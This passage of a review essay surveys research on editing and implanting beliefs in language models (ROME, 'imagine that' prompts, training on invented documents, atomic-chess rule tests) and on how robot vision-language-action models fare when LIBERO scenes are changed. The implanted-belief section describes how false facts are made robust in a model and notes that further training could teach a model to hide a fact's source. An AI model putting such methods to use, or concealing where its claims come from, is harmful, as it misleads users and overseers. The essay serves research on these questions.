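Cohen and colleagues got their best results on RippleEdits by leaving the model unchanged and putting a sentence beginning "Imagine that" before the question. On a random selection of facts, LLaMA averaged 48.7% after editing with ROME and 82.5% with this sentence instead. When it failed with the sentence, it usually declined to answer, for instance by replying that something was unknown. That is sometimes a reasonable reply, since someone who has just learned that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome might well not know who paid for it.

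### The objection that nobody has defined the task

Hase and colleagues list twelve problems with editing a model's beliefs. Several concern how an edited model should answer related questions. If a model is edited to represent Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau as compatriots, they might both be American, both Canadian, or both from somewhere else. If it is edited to represent the moon as made of cheese, it is unclear whether the Apollo astronauts brought back cheese and passed it off as rock. Researchers would like to test edits to such central beliefs because they are the hardest, but nobody can specify the correct answers.

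The objection applies even to simple family facts. Suppose that, according to a model, Carminowe and Prince have different mothers. If an edit makes them brothers, the model could change Carminowe's mother, change Prince's, or conclude that they are half-brothers. The correct answer in RippleEdits is that Prince's mother stays the same, which is sensible but doesn't follow from the edit.

An edit also comes without a source or context, whereas a person who hears that the Space Needle is in London can ask who says so and whether they mean a replica. Hase and colleagues also question whether a language model has one set of beliefs to edit. It learned from text by millions of authors who disagreed, and it may express the beliefs of whichever kind of author the prompt suggests. An edit might then change what the model says when it writes as one kind of author but not as others. Training a model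 to give truthful and consistent answers pushes it toward a single set of beliefs, but nobody knows how far.

Hase and colleagues trained a small network, with 83 million weights, on text about an artificial world where the place people studied affects their likely occupations. They used a statistical model of an ideal reasoner to calculate how each edit should affect other beliefs, which gave them definite answers to check the network against. In one case, they changed the university of a woman called Grace Stone Coates, which should have changed her most probable occupation from Hollywood producer to politician. The network learned the new university but kept the old occupation. When an edit should have changed a connected fact, the network gave the right new answer only 1% of the time.

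This result is less damning than it looks, because the network was tiny and hadn't learned what "and", "or" and "not" mean even before the edits. The ideal reasoner is also open to dispute, because it calculates the occupation from the university alone and gives no separate weight to the sentences that directly called Coates a producer. Someone who had read those sentences many times could reasonably still believe them after learning that she studied elsewhere. AGM's preference for small changes would also favour keeping the occupation.

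### Tests of how deeply a model believes a fact

Slocum and colleagues avoid some of these difficulties by comparing an implanted fact with the facts a model learned in its original training. They call the similarity "belief depth" and measure it by testing whether the model uses the fact in tasks that never mention it, whether it maintains the fact when challenged, and whether its internal activity for the fact resembles its activity for true facts.

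One of their false facts was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. To see whether a model used it, they asked the model for code to run a smart oven, for advice on safety in a commercial bakery, or for an estimate of what a bakery spends on maintaining its equipment. A hotter oven wears out sooner, so the false fact should raise the estimate. They tried 24 false facts, usually one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B.

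Editing the weights with AlphaEdit, a more recent method than ROME, did badly throughout and often implanted one aspect of a fact without the rest. A persuasive prompt did much better on the indirect tasks, but the model often abandoned the fact when another model argued against it. Training on invented documents worked best. The trained models applied most of the facts in their tasks and defended them over four rounds of debate, sometimes trying to persuade their opponent. Longer reasoning made little difference. For example, a Qwen3-32B model trained this way wrote that 350°F is common advice but still chose 450°F.

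How well the documents worked depended on how plausible the fact was:

| Kind of false fact | Example | Did the belief survive challenges? | Could a strict probe tell it from true statements? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 | mostly | no |
| An earlier event | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | mostly | in two cases out of five |
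| A subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | mostly | yes |
| An obvious falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | often not | yes |

The last column comes from a separate experiment on a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B. Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones, and trained probes to find any consistent difference between true and false statements. A difference doesn't prove that the model disbelieves the fact. The invented documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, and the probes may have detected traces of that wording.

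The model with the altered law of gravity used the inverse cube in physics problems, but it correctly marked that law as false when the researchers asked it to find the errors in a text that stated it. What the model believes about gravity therefore depends on the request, as Hase and colleagues' idea of several characters in one model would predict.

The success on indirect tasks has a simpler explanation in some cases, because the description used to generate the documents includes the fact's likely implications, and the training text may have spelled out some of the connections being tested. The editing methods tested on RippleEdits had no such help. But the documents can't have covered every task, and the model also used the false temperature in computer code, which is very different from a news article about cakes.

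Implanting a fact may also change things it should leave alone. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) asked models whether various things were real or fictional. The fictional ones included well-known examples, such as Hogwarts, and made-up names, such as the Ondari River. Models with one fact implanted through documents lost much of the original model's ability to tell these from real things. An implanted fact might therefore seem more deeply held partly because the model has become worse at recognising fictional things in general. Sutradhar and Roger used Qwen3-8B, which is much smaller than the Llama model in Slocum and colleagues' main tests, so the effect could be different in the Llama model.

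Sutradhar and Roger's main aim was to avoid training a model again for every new fact. They trained a single model on documents about thousands of false facts, with each fact in a marked place in the prompt. They then used the same place for new facts that were not in those documents. Before this training, the model often answered in line with such a fact but mentioned that it came from the prompt. It treated the fact as its own knowledge on only 9% of simple questions. That figure rose to 65% after training on 100 facts and to 86% after training on 10,000. For the false claim that New York City is the capital of Canada and lies high in the Himalayas, the tests included a request for a travel itinerary suited to the capital's climate and altitude.

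These beliefs gave way under contradiction more easily than those from training on a single fact. The researchers also used a method that translates a network's internal activity into words. Words such as "false" and "wrong" came up often when the original model processed the false facts, but hardly ever when the trained model did. This suggests that the trained model wasn't internally representing its statements as false. A further round of training rewarded the model for never mentioning the prompt. Its effect is harder to assess, because it could teach a model to hide the source of a fact without bringing the model any closer to believing it.

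### Atomic chess

A prompt can also change a rule that appears many times in a model's training data. Atomic chess uses the same notation and piece movements as ordinary chess, but every capture causes an explosion that removes the capturing piece, the captured piece and any neighbouring pieces except pawns. A player whose king explodes loses. The explosions change the value of many moves. For example, using a queen to take an undefended knight, which wins a knight in ordinary chess, also loses the queen in atomic chess.

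An earlier test, *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), made a smaller change, swapping the starting squares of the knights and bishops in chess. It asked models to judge whether 400 openings were legal, half of which were legal only in ordinary chess and half only after the swap. It also asked where the pieces stood, to distinguish models that had missed the change from those that had registered it but couldn't apply it.

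*Unpropagated Refutation in Atomic Chess* (Co and Konuganti, 2026) uses 200 positions in which the best move in ordinary chess is a severe blunder under the atomic rule. Co and Konuganti explain in *Probing Policy-Level Memorization in Reasoning LLMs via Atomic Chess* that half the positions come from ordinary games and half from atomic ones. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 chose moves in the same positions under both sets of rules, with the atomic rule written out in the prompt.

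The researchers measured how much each move lowered the player's estimated chance of winning. The average loss was 2.1 to 4.6 times as large under the atomic rule as under the ordinary rules. More reasoning narrowed the gap but didn't close it. Performance fell sharply when the researchers removed the atomic rule from the prompt, so the models had been using it to some extent.

These ratios are not error rates, because a mistake can do more damage in atomic chess, where a single explosion may end the game. The models could therefore lose more without making more mistakes. Co and Konuganti also chose positions in which old habits lead into a trap, and the effect didn't appear in positions they hadn't selected this way.

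They also read the models' reasoning and found a recurring pattern they call "unpropagated refutation", in which a model works out that a move is bad under the atomic rule and then plays it anyway. The model has inferred the relevant consequence but fails to use it, like the models that noticed a request was impossible and helped with it regardless. This was a qualitative reading, so it shows that the pattern occurs but not how often. A count would have to exclude positions where the model thought every other move was worse, since a good player may also choose a bad move then.

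### How far a new belief has to spread

It is unreasonable to expect a language model to work out every consequence of a changed fact. If Fodor was right that any belief may bear on any other, nobody could list all the beliefs that a test should cover. People don't work out every consequence of a new belief either. Hase and colleagues point out that someone who sees something puzzling usually thinks about it for a while and then moves on, which is rational because thinking takes time.

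People also miss direct consequences of what they learn. In a 1994 experiment by the psychologists Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert, participants read a series of reports about a warehouse fire. An early report mentioned cans of paint and gas cylinders in a closet, and a later one corrected this, saying the closet had been empty. Most participants remembered the correction, but many still mentioned the paint or the gas when they explained the fire. They seem to have accepted the correction without revising their explanation to fit it.

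It is fairer to judge an edited model against how well it connects other facts of the same kind. If a model can name the river nearest to the Colosseum and describe the way there from Berlin, it should be able to do the same for the Eiffel Tower after an edit places it in Rome. If it can't do this for the Colosseum, its failure with the tower tells us little about the edit. RippleEdits only partly applies this standard, because it checks that a model can recall the separate facts but not that it could combine them before the edit.

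A change to one fact can spread to related answers whether the change is believed or only imagined. Chalmers lists supposition, or assuming something for the sake of reasoning, as a separate attitude from belief. A person asked to "imagine that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome" can name the Tiber as the nearby river while still believing the tower is in Paris. The same may be true of the models in RippleEdits that did best when prompted with "imagine that", and of a chess program or a person who accepts the atomic rule for one game.

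People drop a supposition when they stop pretending, so it makes sense to test whether a model believes a fact by seeing if it keeps to the fact when challenged. But giving up a belief can also be rational. In one of Slocum and colleagues' tests, the prompt tells the model that its developers have just trained it on something false. The warning is true, and a sensible believer would take it seriously. To interpret the result, a tester should give the same warning about a true claim, such as the location of the Colosseum, and see whether the model defends both claims equally.

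By this standard, there is a good case for saying the model that sets its ovens to 450°F believes what it says about cakes. It uses that temperature in unfamiliar tasks without being asked to imagine anything, and it keeps to its answer when challenged. The case is weaker for the model with the inverse cube law, because it returns to the old law when asked to check a text. People can be inconsistent in the same way. Many students who have learned Newton's laws solve textbook problems correctly but then say in casual conversation that a moving object needs a force to keep it going.

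## Robot arms tested with the objects moved

An observer can judge what an edited language model has accepted only from what it writes, but with a robot the observer can also watch where the arm goes. Many robots now run on a vision-language-action model, a network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. Developers usually start with a language model that can also process images and train it further on recordings of people steering a robot through tasks.

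*Towards Backdoor-Based Ownership Verification for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a set-up in which the model receives a picture from a camera overlooking the scene, another from a camera on the robot's wrist, and an instruction such as "put the bowl on the plate". The model produces seven numbers that control the arm and its gripper. The arm moves, the cameras take new pictures, and the cycle repeats. Like Brooks's early robots, the basic design has no stored map, and unlike Shakey, it has no separate planning stage.

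Models produce the numbers in different ways. OpenVLA divides the range of each number into 256 intervals and predicts an interval as if it were the next word in a text. π0 and π0.5, from the company Physical Intelligence, start with random numbers and refine them in small steps into a short sequence of movements.

### How LIBERO scores a robot

Researchers mostly compare these models on LIBERO, a set of 130 simulated household tasks introduced in *LIBERO* (2023) to study how robots transfer knowledge between tasks. Most papers report results for four groups of ten tasks. A model usually attempts each task 50 times, and its score is the share of attempts that succeed before time runs out (*Discover, Learn, and Reinforce*, 2025).

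A program judges success from the state of the simulation, regardless of how the arm produced it. According to RoboVerse, a simulation platform that includes a copy of LIBERO, one object counts as being on another if it is above the other object, touching it and lined up with it.

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *LIBERO-PRO* that the test tasks are the same as the training tasks, except for shifts in the starting positions that are almost too small to see. As with the two cup-fetching robots, an arm that looks for the bowl and one that repeats a movement from training both succeed, scoring 100%.

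The time limit can even favour the second arm, because an arm that looks, misses and tries again may run out of time. *If at First You Don't Succeed, Backtrack* (2026) notes that a widely used version of LIBERO sets its limits just above the length of the longest demonstration, with as few as 15 spare steps on the long tasks.

Repeating recorded movements works surprisingly well even when the scene looks different. To produce training data, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, replayed LIBERO's recorded movements in scenes with new textures, lighting, camera angles or extra objects. More than 20,000 of the 22,400 runs remained after they filtered out the failures. Since replaying a recording requires no visual input, a model's success under such changes is weak evidence that it uses its camera images to locate the bowl.

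### LIBERO-PRO

Zhou and colleagues changed the tasks to tell the two arms apart. They tested three models that had scored high on the standard tasks. The table gives the range of average success rates across the four groups of tasks.

| What changed | OpenVLA | π0 | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 93–99% | 82–98% | 93–98% |
| Colour, texture or size of the objects | 81–98% | 79–95% | 92–98% |
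| Wording of the instruction | 96–98% | 82–97% | 93–97% |
| Surroundings, such as the work surface | 0–98% | 27–60% | 46–73% |
| Positions of the objects | 0% | 0–2% | 8–38% |
| The task itself, using familiar objects and actions | 0% | 0% | 0–1% |

When Zhou and colleagues varied how far they moved an object in the simulation, OpenVLA and π0 failed completely beyond 0.2 units, while π0.5 still had some success up to 0.4 units. In the group where π0.5 averaged 38%, it succeeded in at least 88% of attempts at four tasks and in none at the other six.

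The scores for reworded instructions are weak evidence of understanding, because the arm still put the salad dressing in the basket when the instruction was just "xxx". When alphabet soup stood in the dressing's place, the arm reached for the soup. When Zhou and colleagues removed the target, the arm made nearly the same movement, much as Fabre's wasp sealed its empty burrow. They illustrate these results with individual runs and don't give success rates, but the last row of the table supports the same conclusion, since the models almost never did a different task when asked to.

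### LIBERO-Plus

Fei and colleagues tested ten models under seven kinds of change. These are the success rates, in percent, for three that scored above 94 on the original tasks:

| What changed | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 | UniVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 97.1 | 94.2 | 95.2 |
| Background textures | 92.4 | 78.5 | 80.0 |
| Lighting | 85.8 | 79.6 | 59.1 |
| Wording of the instruction | 81.5 | 61.0 | 71.8 |
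| Layout of the objects | 77.1 | 70.4 | 34.3 |
| Blur, fog and similar image noise | 76.7 | 79.4 | 25.3 |
| View from the outside camera | 59.7 | 15.8 | 4.3 |
| Starting pose of the arm | 37.2 | 6.6 | 50.3 |

The layout scores are much higher than LIBERO-PRO's scores for moved objects partly because they combine two changes. Adding unfamiliar objects made little difference to several models, but moving the target lowered their success considerably.

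In the last row, the bowl is in its usual place and only the arm's starting pose has changed. The result is what one would expect of an arm that repeats a fixed series of movements, which would end in the wrong place if the arm started somewhere else. But it doesn't prove that π0 failed to locate the bowl, since π0 may not have learned how to get there from the new pose.

Fei and colleagues also gave OpenVLA-OFT a blank instruction. It did about as well as before on the group of tasks with different objects, and much worse only on the long tasks. When they changed the instruction and the goal from one object in the scene to another, its success rate fell almost to zero, and the arm usually reached for the original object.

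The models do use their cameras, however, and aren't simply replaying recorded movements. They almost never succeeded when every picture was blacked out. When only the outside camera was blacked out, three models still succeeded in 43 to 67% of attempts, using the close view from the wrist camera. They may go to a familiar place and use vision mainly to adjust the grasp.

### Where the bowl is and where it used to be

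For models that fail whenever an object moves, the projection thesis is mostly right about why an observer would say that the robot knows where the bowl is. The models have learned where the bowl stood in training, and an observer who watches only the standard test assumes that they are keeping track of it. Rosenschein's definition would support the observer's claim in LIBERO's original scenes. If the bowl always stands in the same place in a given scene, a state that identifies the scene also carries the information about where the bowl is. The state no longer carries that information once the bowl can stand elsewhere.

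π0.5 needs a different description. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, examined six models with methods like those that other researchers used to look for maps in the taxi and Othello networks. They recorded where the gripper first closed after they had swapped the target with another object. Five models closed it almost exclusively at the target's old place. π0.5 usually did so too, but it reached the moved object in 42 of 200 attempts.

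Zhang and colleagues left a scene unchanged but asked for a different object in it, to find out why the arms went to the old place. OpenVLA-OFT and two other models went to the place used in the scene's usual task, regardless of the instruction. π0 and its variant π0-FAST went to where the newly requested object had stood in its own training scenes, and π0.5 did so in most attempts. These three models responded to the object's name, but used it to select a location from training.

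In π0.5, the attention from the object's name to the camera image followed the object. When a wine bottle was moved, the share of this attention on its new position rose from 0 to 30%. In π0 and π0-FAST, the attention didn't follow the bottle.

Attention alone doesn't show that a model uses what it has found, so Zhang and colleagues blocked parts of the network. The instruction can affect the movement directly or through the part that processes the picture. They left out cases where the moved object happened to be in a position used in training for another task, which reduced the original count from 42 to 29. Blocking the route through the picture lowered this count to 0, while blocking the direct route raised it to 64. In the original scenes, π0.5 reached the object in 199 of 200 attempts even with the direct route blocked, so the standard test doesn't reveal that the two routes can conflict.

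π0.5 therefore has an internal state that tracks the object and affects the arm, but a learned link between the name and the old place usually overrides it. Zhang and colleagues used this finding to correct the model without further training. At each refining step, π0.5 changes its provisional movement in a direction v. If v_g is the part of v that depends on the object's name reaching the picture, and v_d the part that depends on the direct route, they replace v with

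v + a × v_g − v_d

where a sets how much to strengthen the first route. On ten tasks with moved objects, this raised the success rate from 16.6% to 40.8%.

### Wider training and unfamiliar homes

LIBERO's demonstrations barely require a model to locate the bowl, just as shortest routes barely required the taxi networks to learn the whole map. More varied training data helps, but mostly with the conditions that vary in it. When Fei and colleagues trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on their replayed movements, its overall score on LIBERO-Plus rose from 67.9% to 79.5%. With changed camera views, its score rose from 55.6% to 92.8%, but the training views differed from the test views by only 5 degrees. With changed starting poses, which the new training data didn't include, it rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%.

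Newer models do better. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports 80.0% on LIBERO-Plus for ABot-M0, a model trained only on the original LIBERO tasks. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 87.8% overall for its own model and 96.2% with changed starting poses, the change that had reduced π0's score to 6.6%. The paper states that its method doesn't by itself handle large rearrangements of the scene.

Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* (2025) explains that each home has different objects in different places, which makes real homes a harder test. The company trained the π0.5 model on robot and web data, and a robot running it then cleaned kitchens in homes that were not in that data. It put dishes in the sink, closed cabinets and wiped up spills, which an arm that could only return to positions learned in training could not have done.

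Zhang and colleagues found that π0.5's attention already followed moved objects before its training on LIBERO, whereas π0's did not. The broad training probably gave π0.5 the ability to find things, and LIBERO's repetitive demonstrations then taught it to go back to the old place instead, a shortcut it usually follows.

The largest recent home test is of Helix 2.5, a model for humanoid robots that the American company Figure presented on 17 September 2026. Figure first trained it on Index, a large collection of videos of people doing everyday things, and then on separate data for tidying toys, folding towels and making beds. According to Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026), the test took place in 30 San Francisco Bay Area homes where Figure had never collected data, and nobody adjusted the model for any of them. The previous version depended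 on data from the places where it would work.

To tidy a living room, the robot had to put 13 to 15 scattered toys in a basket, with at most a minute for each. An attempt failed if the robot missed even one toy or if a human intervened for safety. A robot that succeeded with each toy 96% of the time would clear 14 of them in about 56% of attempts. Леви's *Подход Figure строится на предварительном обучении* reports that Helix 2.5 succeeded in 237 of 420 attempts, or 56%, across all three chores. The same network without the training on Index succeeded in 8.3% of attempts.

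The homes, toys, towels and bedding were new compared with the data for the three chores. An AI model checked this, and people reviewed the result. The check didn't cover Index, which probably contains many similar rooms and toys. Even so, no stored movement would fit toys scattered around an unfamiliar room, so the robot must have found them with its cameras. Figure itself cautions that general humanoid robotics is not solved, according to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*.

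### Robots that predict what will happen

Some newer robots run on a world action model, which combines predicting the future with choosing movements. *From World Models to World Action Models* (2026) describes one design in which a video model generates a possible future and a second network computes the movements that would bring it about. This bears on the frame problem because an accurate video of Dennett's wagon leaving the room would show the bomb leaving with it and the walls staying as they were, though nobody had written a rule about either.

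NVIDIA's DreamZero predicts video and movements together. *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (2026) reports that, in tests on real robots, DreamZero generalised to new tasks and surroundings more than twice as well as leading vision-language-action models. The benefit need not come from predicting video before each movement. *MachEmbodied-U0* (2026) cites Fast-WAM, a model that benefits from learning to predict video in training, even though it skips the prediction when it controls the robot.

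Physical Intelligence's π0.7, from April 2026, uses a small world model to generate pictures of what the next stage of a task should look like. The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* describes a test in which π0.7 had to load a sweet potato into an air fryer. The model failed on its own but succeeded when a person coached it step by step. The company found only two training episodes in which a robot closed an air fryer, but the data also included recordings of a different arm opening one and putting a bottle inside. The company concedes that with so much varied data, it can hardly determine which tasks are new to the model. A tester who moves a bowl in LIBERO can tell that its position is new, because the demonstrations show exactly where the bowl stood before.
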